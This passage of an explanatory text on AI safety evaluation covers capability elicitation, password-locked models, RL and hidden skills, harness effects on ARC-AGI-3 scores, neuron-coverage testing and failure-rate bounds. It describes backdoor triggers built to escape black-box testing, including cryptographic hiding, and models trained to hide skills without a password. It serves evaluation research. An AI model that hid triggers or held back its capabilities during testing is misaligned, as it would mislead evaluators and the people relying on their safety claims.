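Sometimes the auditor doesn't search. In the audits for compliance with harmful instructions, safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor unless it had the existing program. Similarly, *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that auditors that have to play malicious users refuse or fail to bring out the harmful behaviour, which makes the target look safer than it is.

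Researchers can measure how often a search misses flaws only if they use models whose flaws they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models that have planted hidden behaviours, and runs an investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools because a single run is unreliable. This is similar to testing a debugging tool on programs with known faults, although planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident.

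A failed search proves more if the flaw gives some sign before it appears fully. A model that fits Wolf's mixture would give such signs. In the worked example, the bad source produces about one answer in 1,000 after five sentences and one in 16 after eight, so a program that detected the first few bad answers could keep searching in the same direction.

An all-or-nothing trigger has no partial effects for testers to follow. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave unsafely only in contexts that testers rarely sample. If a trigger occurs in a share ε of the inputs and a tester tries *m* of them at random, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't remove the problem, because until the trigger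 appears the answers are the same as a safe model's. Someone who plants a trigger can hide it even better with cryptography, so that no evaluator with realistic computing power can tell the model from a safe one without a secret key.

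## Why are some capabilities discovered only after release?

Testers can miss a skill, just as they can miss a trigger for bad behaviour, because nobody tried the right prompt. Unlike such a trigger, a skill may be harmless or even useful, as when a chatbot is better at arithmetic than its developer thought. An undiscovered skill becomes dangerous when someone has relied on its absence. Suppose a developer releases a model without safeguards against hacking because it did badly in hacking tests. If a user later finds a way to make it hack well, the developer's reason for releasing it without safeguards was already wrong at the time of release.

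This makes an undiscovered capability a latent condition in Reason's sense, although the weakness is in the safety argument rather than in the model. The capability is hardly a discrete defect, since developers rarely write a specification that forbids a model from having a particular capability.

### A measured score is a lower bound

*Elicitation* is the general name for getting a model to show what it can do. The method might be a prompt, a set of tools, or further training. Let *S*(*w*, *e*) be the average score on some task when testers start from a model with weights *w* and use method *e*. The model's capability at the task is the best score that any method in a set *E* can reach:

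*C*(*w*) = max *S*(*w*, *e*) over all *e* in *E*

Testers try only some of these methods, a smaller set *T*, and report the best result:

*M* = max *S*(*w*, *e*) over all *e* in *T*, so *M* ≤ *C*(*w*)

A model's measured score is the best result from any method tried so far, so trying another method can raise it but can't lower it. Someone who invents a better prompt a year after release can therefore raise the score even though the weights haven't changed. However many methods fail, testers can't conclude that a model lacks a skill, because one success with another method would show that the model has it.

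The inequality holds for true averages, but a test with few questions can still overestimate a model's ability. If 20 prompts all have a true score of 50% and testers try each on 100 questions, the best will score about 59% by luck. Testers can correct this error by retesting the winning prompt on new questions, but that won't reveal whether a prompt they never thought of would have scored higher.

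Deciding what to allow into *E* is harder. If any prompt counts, every model can do everything, because a prompt can contain the answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal rule that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. Most cases are less clear than translating French words, where a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

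### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known example of a late discovery dates from 2022. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave a version of GPT-3 arithmetic problems in words and added the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The model then wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt asked it for the final number. MultiArith and GSM8K are two collections of such problems:

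| Prompt, with the same model | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Other researchers had already found the method in the last row, but it needed suitable examples for each task, whereas the single sentence worked on many tasks. A tester who had run only the test in the first row would have concluded that the model could barely do this kind of arithmetic.

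Part of the improvement on some tasks came from getting answers in the right form, not from better reasoning. In one task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four people had each flipped it or left it alone. Without the added sentence, it scored 12.8% with one way of asking for the final answer and 53.8% with another. Guessing would get about half right, so the 12.8% mostly reflects answers in the wrong form. On MultiArith, the same change of wording raised the score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so most of the improvement from the added sentence had another cause.

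The sentence also lowered the score on a set of commonsense questions from 68.8% to 64.6%. No single prompt is best for everything, so testers have to search again for each skill they care about.

### Skills behind a password

Experiments like Kojima's show which methods worked, but not how much ability was left undiscovered. Measuring that takes models with known hidden skills, much like the planted behaviours in AuditBench. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

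Further training on good answers worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have drawn on a skill that was already there. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries little information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each had its own password.

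The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Examples from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, which used examples written by an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any skill at which a model is better than its testers, because nobody could write good examples.

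Testers who can't write good answers may still recognise them. In one method that uses this ability, the model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill, but it did poorly on mathematics when the visible answers imitated a model that almost never solved a problem.

These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the models, so it may have been easier to elicit than a skill that arises by accident. In a toy task, models that had the password from the start of training did eventually unlock, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards.

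### Why training needs a first success

The mathematics case failed because the training had no correct answers to build on. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the reason for a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of *G* answers, and a program gives each a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

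*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) ÷ (standard deviation of *r* + a small constant)

If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38, so the model moves towards the correct answer. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Testers may therefore miss a skill that never appears in the samples, even if they train the model.

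### Revealing a skill or adding one

Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check is now a standard way to improve models at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing skills more reliable, a developer could in principle find them before this training by sampling more answers from the model.

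Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning reveals capabilities the base model already has. They used *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. At *k* = 1, the models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models, but as *k* grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. On this account, reinforcement learning makes good answers common by giving up some rarer ones. Training a model to copy solutions from a stronger one instead raised *pass@k* across the whole range of *k*.

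The base models may have been guessing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer as correct only if the reasoning was also sound. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every *k* up to 1,024. They also explain that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning and so receives a positive advantage on average.

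Wen and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the reasoning, with some checks by hand. Yue and colleagues had read some of the answers themselves, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems that a base model had solved. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the base models' success.

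Other studies tested whether training can teach a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it had only learned separately. The ability carried over to a different task if the model already had that task's basic skills. The researchers saw no such effect from ordinary next-token training on the same data. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the opposite for a similar problem. Reinforcement learning achieved nothing if the earlier training had included no combinations, though it did extend two-part combinations to longer ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but mostly failed at problems that needed two of them together.

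The model's training before reinforcement learning explains some of this disagreement. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found the narrowing effect when a model had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions. Applying reinforcement learning directly to an earlier version of the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32.

Qu (2026) shows in *Primitives and Paths* that a score of zero can mislead at such a starting point. He taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 48215 into 82154 and then into 12154. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but had never seen them combined. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that needed both operations, and all 9,600 of its attempts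 failed.

After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, got 47.6% right at the first attempt, averaged over three runs. According to the training records, Gemma improved because it had some earlier success to build on. Before training, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems, which were separate from the test problems, at least once in 64 attempts. A tester who saw only the 9,600 failures could not have distinguished Gemma from the other two models.

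Testing the parts of a skill separately can also mislead. Qu trained some models on the second operation only as part of combinations. These models almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. A developer could therefore be wrong to conclude that a model can't do a dangerous task because it failed a separate test of one necessary step.

These were toy tasks, and Qu doesn't claim that the results carry over to large models. But the results suggest that revealing a capability and adding one differ only in degree. A language model usually gives every possible answer some probability, so in a trivial sense every solution is already there. Whether training "reveals" a solution depends on how many samples one would be willing to draw from the model before training. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large *k* even random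 text would contain the right answer, and they base their argument on realistic values such as 128 and 1,024.

For a safety argument, who can train the model matters more. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can train it, and the developer has to count any training they could afford as elicitation. Eliciting a capability may not take much training. Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 problems in each of three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. If the developer only sells access to a fixed model, users can't train it, and a safety argument can leave training out for as long as the weights stay secret.

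### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

Even the best models still perform very differently depending on the elicitation method. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Players score higher if they need few moves compared with humans. Software called a *harness* connects a language model to the game and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next.

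In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping the oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the games kept out of public view:

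| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings, but the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. At that setting, the higher-scoring Provider Adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098, so spending more on a test doesn't guarantee better elicitation.

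OpenAI had noticed the problem that July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this.

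Confusing the two harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a popular comparison, which TNW had also printed, in which Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

### Which system was tested?

One can object that the better harness adds a capability that Astra lacks, just as a calculator helps a person with sums without making them good at arithmetic. This is true of some tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, plan fights and predict patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

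The objection is weaker for the Provider Adapter, which gives no information about the games. It preserves reasoning that the model produced and the Standard harness discards. This kind of memory also isn't enough to win, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, though on a different set of games. Still, deciding what to write down is also a skill, and the Standard harness tests it. ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level generality should manage with its own notes. The Provider Adapter therefore shows how well Astra can learn a game when it has less note-keeping to do.

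Running a weaker model in the same harness helps show how much of a score comes from the harness. If the score stays high, most of it comes from the harness. If it drops sharply, the stronger model must be contributing something that the harness can't supply. This doesn't separate the two contributions completely, because a tool may help only models good enough to use it.

A safety argument doesn't need to settle how much of a capability comes from the model and how much from the tools and memory around it. To find out what could go wrong after release, evaluators have to test the model with the tools and memory that users will have, including those that users can build themselves. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and condensed histories in its own products, so the Provider Adapter is closer to what its customers use. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal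 conditions, but its scores can badly understate what a released system can do.

Some evaluators have begun to report these conditions along with the score. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both harnesses and lists the reasoning effort and cost of each run. Qu proposes that researchers fix the number of samples and the sampling method before they see what training achieves, and report how the conclusions change with the thresholds. Cai and colleagues label a problem "Beyond" a model's present boundary if the model fails it 256 times, and they measure that boundary again after every round of training. With such details, a developer can say that a model stayed below 20% with certain prompts, tools and budgets. That statement remains true even if someone finds a better method, which could disprove a claim that the model cannot do the task.

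Readers can't tell from a list of methods how good the methods were. Evaluators could test this by trying the same methods on a password-locked model and reporting how much of the known skill they recovered. They would have little reason to trust a low score on the real model if they had recovered only half of that skill, and more reason if they had recovered all of it.

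## What does test coverage measure in a neural network?

A developer can report every prompt, tool and budget that testers used on a model without showing how much the testers left untried. For ordinary code, programmers partly solve this problem by measuring *coverage*, the share of a defined list of items, such as lines of code, that a set of tests has exercised. Since 2017, researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks, usually by counting neurons instead of lines.

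### What coverage of code can show

A program branches wherever a condition determines which of two paths it takes, and *branch coverage* is the share of branches that at least one test has taken. The parcel program described earlier checks only whether the parcel weighs more than 10 kg, so it has two branches. A test with an 11 kg parcel takes one of them, so coverage is 50%. Adding a test with a 9 kg parcel brings coverage to 100%.

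Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, set out what makes such a number useful. It must never fall when testers add tests, it must not depend on the order of the tests, and it should have a known maximum. If *A* and *B* are sets of tests and *C* is the coverage, the rule against falling is

if *A* ⊆ *B*, then *C*(*A*) ≤ *C*(*B*)

Code coverage has these properties because testers tick items off a finite list. A new test can't remove a tick, and coverage is complete when every item has one. A team can stop when it reaches the maximum, although 100% is often impractical because some items are unreachable and others aren't worth the effort. The unticked items are also useful to know, because testing can't have revealed a fault in a line that never ran.

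Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct. The 9 kg and 11 kg parcels cover both branches of the parcel program without revealing its fault, the wrong price at exactly 10 kg. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the tariff had a surcharge for long parcels and the programmer forgot to include it, the tests could still cover every line of the program.

Testers who rely on coverage assume that inputs that run the same code either all fail or all succeed, as Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) explain in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. This assumption is only approximate even for code, since the parcels of 9 kg and 10 kg take the same branch and only one gets the right price. A branch that no test has taken is still an obvious place to test next.

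### From lines to neurons

A tester learns almost nothing about a network from code coverage, because the same short code processes every input. A photograph of a dog goes through the same multiplications and additions as a photograph of a cat, so a single test can cover nearly all the code. The activations, however, differ between the two photographs.

Pei, Cao and colleagues therefore introduced *neuron coverage* in 2017, with a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold *t* for at least one test input:

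neuron coverage = number of neurons that exceed *t* at least once ÷ number of neurons

Suppose that a layer has four neurons and a tester shows the network three pictures:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Picture B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Picture C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, picture A covers only neuron 1, picture B adds neuron 2, and picture C adds neuron 3, so coverage rises from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. The same three pictures would give 100% with a threshold of 0.15 and 50% with a threshold of 0.75, and nothing about the network determines which threshold is right.

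In 2018, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed several finer measures in a tool called DeepGauge. Some of them compare each activation with the range that the neuron showed on the training data. If that range is 0 to 1 for all four neurons, the three pictures score as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, *t* = 0.5 | Neurons above the threshold at least once | 3 of 4, or 75% |
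| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 10 | Sections reached, with each neuron's training range cut into ten | 11 of 40, or 27.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons pushed above their training maximum | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Top-*k* coverage, *k* = 1 | Neurons that were the most active in their layer for some picture | 3 of 4, or 75% |

Another variant, neuron boundary coverage, also counts activations below the training minimum. All these measures are as sound in form as code coverage, because each has a finite list of items and a maximum, and none falls when testers add a test.

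Their weakness is that a neuron, unlike a branch, is not a unit of logic. The earlier toy network passed three facts about a road scene through two neurons. A clear stop sign gives activations of 1 and 0, and a snowy scene gives −0.5 and 0.87. With a threshold of 0.5, these two scenes cover both neurons, so coverage is 100%. But a stop sign in snow at dusk gives activations of zero, the same as an empty road. Testing that scene would reveal a dangerous failure but would not raise coverage, because neither neuron exceeds the threshold. Counting internal features instead of neurons might help, but the tester would first need a list of those features.

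### Early doubts

Researchers began to question neuron coverage within about two years. A few inputs are usually enough to reach a high value, and near its maximum, coverage can't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a thin one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues objected in a 2019 paper titled *There is limited correlation between coverage and robustness for deep neural networks*. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues asked in 2020 whether the measure was meaningful. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, the 2020 study found that raising coverage could produce less natural inputs and that coverage could correlate negatively with finding faults.

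Part of the trouble was that the inventors of the measures had mostly supported them by showing that coverage rises when testers add adversarial examples. According to Aghababaeyan and colleagues, later studies confirmed this but found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of wrong answers when the test set contained only natural inputs, such as ordinary photographs. Adversarial examples also break the assumption that similar inputs fail or succeed together.

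### Counting faults by their symptoms

To test whether coverage finds faults, researchers need a way to count a network's faults. The number of wrong answers is a poor measure, because a hundred mistakes may have one cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar mistakes and counted each group as one fault.

They worked with six pairings of an image classifier and a dataset. For each picture a classifier got wrong, they recorded 512 features measured by a separate network, along with the right label and the wrong one. A clustering program then grouped the pictures. The number of groups ranged from 85 to 187. Even for the same collection of handwritten digits, it was 85 with one classifier and 137 with another.

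They checked the method on two classifiers. For each of the ten largest groups, they retrained each classifier with 85% of the group's pictures and tested it on the remaining 15%. Before retraining, the classifiers had got all of these held-back pictures wrong. Afterwards, they got 67% and 69% of them right on average. On pictures from other groups, the retrained classifiers got 28% and 30% right.

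This is decent evidence that mistakes in the same group tend to share a cause. It also shows that these "faults" are far from being discrete defects, since repairing one group corrected more than a quarter of the mistakes in other groups. The number of groups also depends on the clustering program's settings, which the researchers tuned by comparing quality scores and inspecting the results.

They then drew 60 random test sets at each of several sizes and compared the coverage of each set with the number of groups it hit. They used the rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the test sets in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the correlations with the number of faults were these:

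| Measure | 100 pictures | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| Top-*k* coverage | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Neuron boundary coverage had a statistically significant correlation with faults at two test-set sizes, but it was negative for 100 pictures and positive for 200, so a tester could not have known whether a high value was a good sign or a bad one. Coverage sometimes did better with other classifiers. On a collection of small photographs, top-*k* coverage correlated significantly with faults at three of the five sizes, but the correlation almost disappeared at 1,000 pictures. The researchers' conclusion that coverage and faults are uncorrelated is therefore a little too strong, but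 a correlation that appears only at some test-set sizes isn't much use.

The last row of the table doesn't involve the tested network at all. *Geometric diversity* measures how different the inputs are from one another. Each picture becomes a list of features, which one can imagine as an arrow, and the diversity is the squared volume that the arrows span:

*G* = det(*V* *V*ᵀ)

Here *V* is a table with one row of features per picture. For two pictures whose feature vectors have length 1, *G* is 1 when the vectors are at right angles and 0.25 when they are 30 degrees apart. Two identical pictures give 0.

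The correlations for geometric diversity were fairly steady but modest. The highest in the table, 0.39, accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. The comparison may also favour diversity, because the researchers used the same separate network to measure diversity and to group the mistakes. They partly checked for this by clustering all the pictures, including those the classifier got right. Test sets that covered more of these clusters did not contain more faults.

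### Coverage without a threshold

Yuan, Pang and Wang wanted a measure that didn't need an arbitrary threshold. In 2023 they proposed *Neural Coverage*, or NLC, which uses the exact activations. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance, the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. For a layer of *m* neurons, it also includes the covariances, which measure how far pairs of neurons vary together:

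NLC of a layer = (1 ÷ *m*²) × Σ |cov(*n*ᵢ, *n*ⱼ)|, summed over all *i* and *j*

The NLC of the whole network is the sum over its layers. A high value means that the tests have produced widely spread activations.

Kim and colleagues object that this measure isn't coverage, because adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100) ÷ 2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) ÷ 4 = 62.5. The larger set scores 37.5% lower, even though it contains both of the original tests.

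The inventors of NLC had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests:

| Order of the tests | NLC after the first pair | NLC after both pairs |
|---|---|---|
| +10 and −10, then +5 and −5 | 100 | 100, with the second pair ignored |
| +5 and −5, then +10 and −10 | 25 | 62.5 |

Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard image test sets 20 times and computed NLC for three classifiers. On the simpler set, the lowest value was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest, depending on the classifier. On the more complex set, ImageNet, it was 7.46% to 10.42% below. Two teams testing the same network on the same images in a different order could therefore report noticeably different coverage.

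NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. It adds up all the layers, but the last layer supplied more than 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. They suggest reporting each layer separately, as programmers report coverage for each file.

They accept that NLC could still help a program search for new tests. But they doubt that a continuous quantity can offer the benefits of a checklist unless someone first divides it into regions, which brings back the arbitrary choices NLC was meant to avoid. They leave open whether some measure of volume might solve the problem.

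A good coverage measure also need not score highest on the tests that find the most faults. One test that crashes a program normally covers less code than a large set of tests that all pass. Yuan and colleagues assumed otherwise when they evaluated NLC. They ranked pictures by how likely the pictures were to reveal faults and expected coverage to follow the same ranking. They treated pictures with adversarial changes too weak to alter the classifier's answer as poor tests. Kim and colleagues tried such pictures on 101 networks with deliberately planted faults. The altered pictures exposed 46 of the faults, and the unaltered pictures exposed 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures were better, but they were clearly not useless.

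### Errors and harmless noise in language models

Most of this work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their models ranged from BERT, with 110 million weights, to a version of Llama with 7 billion, all far smaller than current commercial systems.

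With 5,000 ordinary texts, BERT's neuron coverage was again saturated, at 100% for a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% for 0.5, so further tests could hardly raise it. At 0.75, BERT's coverage was 83.0% and Llama's was 37.1%.

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors or merely to new inputs. They started with texts that the models handled correctly and altered each one slightly in two ways, one that left the model's answer unchanged and one that made it wrong. When the task was to identify whether two questions had the same meaning, changing "How" to "Htow" left the answer correct, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong.

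Harmless and harmful alterations raised coverage by nearly the same amount. For models of Llama's type, strong neuron activation coverage rose by 21.8 percentage points with harmless changes and 22.6 with harmful ones. Overall, the erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, or 0.28% by another calculation in the same results. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to errors, but so weakly that a tester could hardly use it to recognise them.

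Coverage was better at measuring variety. When Ren and colleagues compared a set of texts from one category with an equally large set from two, most measures gave the mixed set a higher score. BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 67.5% to 83.0%. The measures ranked three such sets in the expected order in 30 of 33 cases.

They also ranked test sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases when the less varied sets were many slightly altered copies of a few texts. That result needs more caution, because Ren and colleagues took their assumption about the correct order from the study that introduced NLC. Kim and colleagues had criticised that assumption, showing that altered copies of 100 well-chosen pictures could keep most of a full test set's diversity as measured inside the network.

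Coverage might still be useful as a guide for generating tests. As DeepHunter does with pictures, Ren and colleagues kept the altered texts that raised coverage as starting points for further changes. They generated 10,000 texts with each strategy, including purely random changes for comparison, and counted those that made a model go wrong:

| Strategy | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
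|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined strategy raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, an increase of 4.56 percentage points. This matches the paper's abstract, but the 3.35% in its introduction matches none of these results. The increase amounts to 29% more errors for the same number of texts, though Ren and colleagues call it slight. Ordinary neuron coverage added almost nothing by itself, since a difference of 15 could easily be chance.

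However, the table shows the number of errors, not the number of distinct causes. A developer would learn little from the 456 extra errors if most of them came from weaknesses that random changes had already exposed. Grouping the errors, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did, would have helped to show whether this was the case.

### An alarm for unusual prompts

Coverage is sensitive to unusual inputs, which makes it a poor measure of testing but may make it useful for monitoring a model. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a language model past its safety training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that jailbreaks and normal prompts produce clearly different patterns of coverage, and used the difference to classify prompts with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This method classifies one prompt at a time,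 so a developer who uses it still doesn't know how many kinds of unusual prompt the tests have missed.

Size also limits which measures are practical. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the activations for 8,000 prompts. They left out the measures that need each neuron's range over the training data, because running the whole training set through a large language model would take too long. The omitted measures include strong neuron activation and neuron boundary coverage, which gave Ren and colleagues the best single results in generating errors.

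### Coverage of the inputs

Testers can avoid these problems by listing situations instead of neurons. *Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all combinations of a given number of attributes that appear in a test set. It fits the finding that most failures in ordinary software require only a few conditions to occur together.

Suppose that the makers of a pedestrian detector choose three attributes with two values each: the light, the weather, and whether the person has a bicycle. Any two attributes can combine in four ways, and there are three pairs of attributes, so a tester has 12 pairs of values to cover. Four scenes are enough:

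| Light | Weather | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Clear | No |
| Day | Snow | Yes |
| Dusk | Clear | Yes |
| Dusk | Snow | No |

These scenes cover every pair, but only four of the eight combinations of all three attributes. For example, no scene shows a person with a bicycle in snow at dusk. The same test set therefore covers 100% of pairs but only 50% of triples.

Somebody then points out that pedestrians may carry umbrellas. With this fourth attribute, there are 24 pairs of values. Nobody in the four scenes has an umbrella, so the scenes cover only 18 of the pairs, and coverage drops from 100% to 75% even though the network and the tests haven't changed. Combinatorial coverage can therefore fall when testers think of a new attribute, although, unlike NLC, it never falls when they add a test.

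*Scenario coverage* applies a similar idea to whole situations. Engineers divide the operating domain into scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at dusk, and report the share they have tested on a track, on the road or in simulation. They also have to decide how much weight to give each scenario. In the earlier example of a pedestrian detector, the operating domain contained three scenes: walking in daylight, walking at dusk, and pushing a bicycle at dusk. A tester who tries only the two walking scenes has covered 67% of the list, or 99.9% if the scenes are weighted by how often they occur. Both figures are correct, but the tests miss the only scene in the domain where the detector fails.

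Coverage can also depend on how engineers divide the list. If they split walking in daylight into ten scenarios by the colour of the pedestrian's coat and test all ten, they will have covered 11 of 12 scenarios. Coverage rises from 67% to 92%, although nobody has tested the bicycle. The detector may also fail in a scenario that has been tested, because detecting one pedestrian crossing at dusk doesn't show that it can detect every pedestrian, on every street and in every coat.

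A computer can generate the items instead. In 2023, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa developed a method that uses a second network to reduce each input to a few learned features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests contain. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlated strongly with finding faults. Engineers don't have to think of every attribute, but the learned features may not represent kinds of scene that were missing from the second network's training data.

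The choice of which items to count is therefore part of the safety argument, and the developer who chooses them usually benefits from a high score. A list of scenes has a practical advantage over a list of neurons because a cyclist or a regulator can read it and notice what is missing.

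## What can testing say about failures nobody has seen?

A list of scenes leaves out whatever nobody thought to include. Testers can do without a list by drawing inputs at random from the situations in which people will use the system. They don't need to know which flaws exist, or how many. If enough random tests pass, testers can calculate a low upper limit on how often the remaining flaws together cause failures.

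### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose that a system fails on a random input with probability *p*, and that the tests are independent of one another. The chance that *n* tests all pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The chance falls to 5% when *np* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. After *n* clean tests, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

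*p* ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

By the *rule of three*, 3,000 clean tests put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000 uses, with 95% confidence. A system that failed that often would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show this. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean tests. One failure among 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

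The rule applies to ordinary programs as well as networks. If one parcel in 10,000 weighs exactly 10 kg, a test of 3,000 random parcels has about a 74% chance of missing the parcel program's fault. But a programmer can also find the faulty line by reading the code, whereas someone testing a network usually has only the test results.

It also matters whether the test questions are independent. Asking a chatbot the same ten questions 300 times each gives 3,000 answers but little evidence about any other question.

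### A million years of flying

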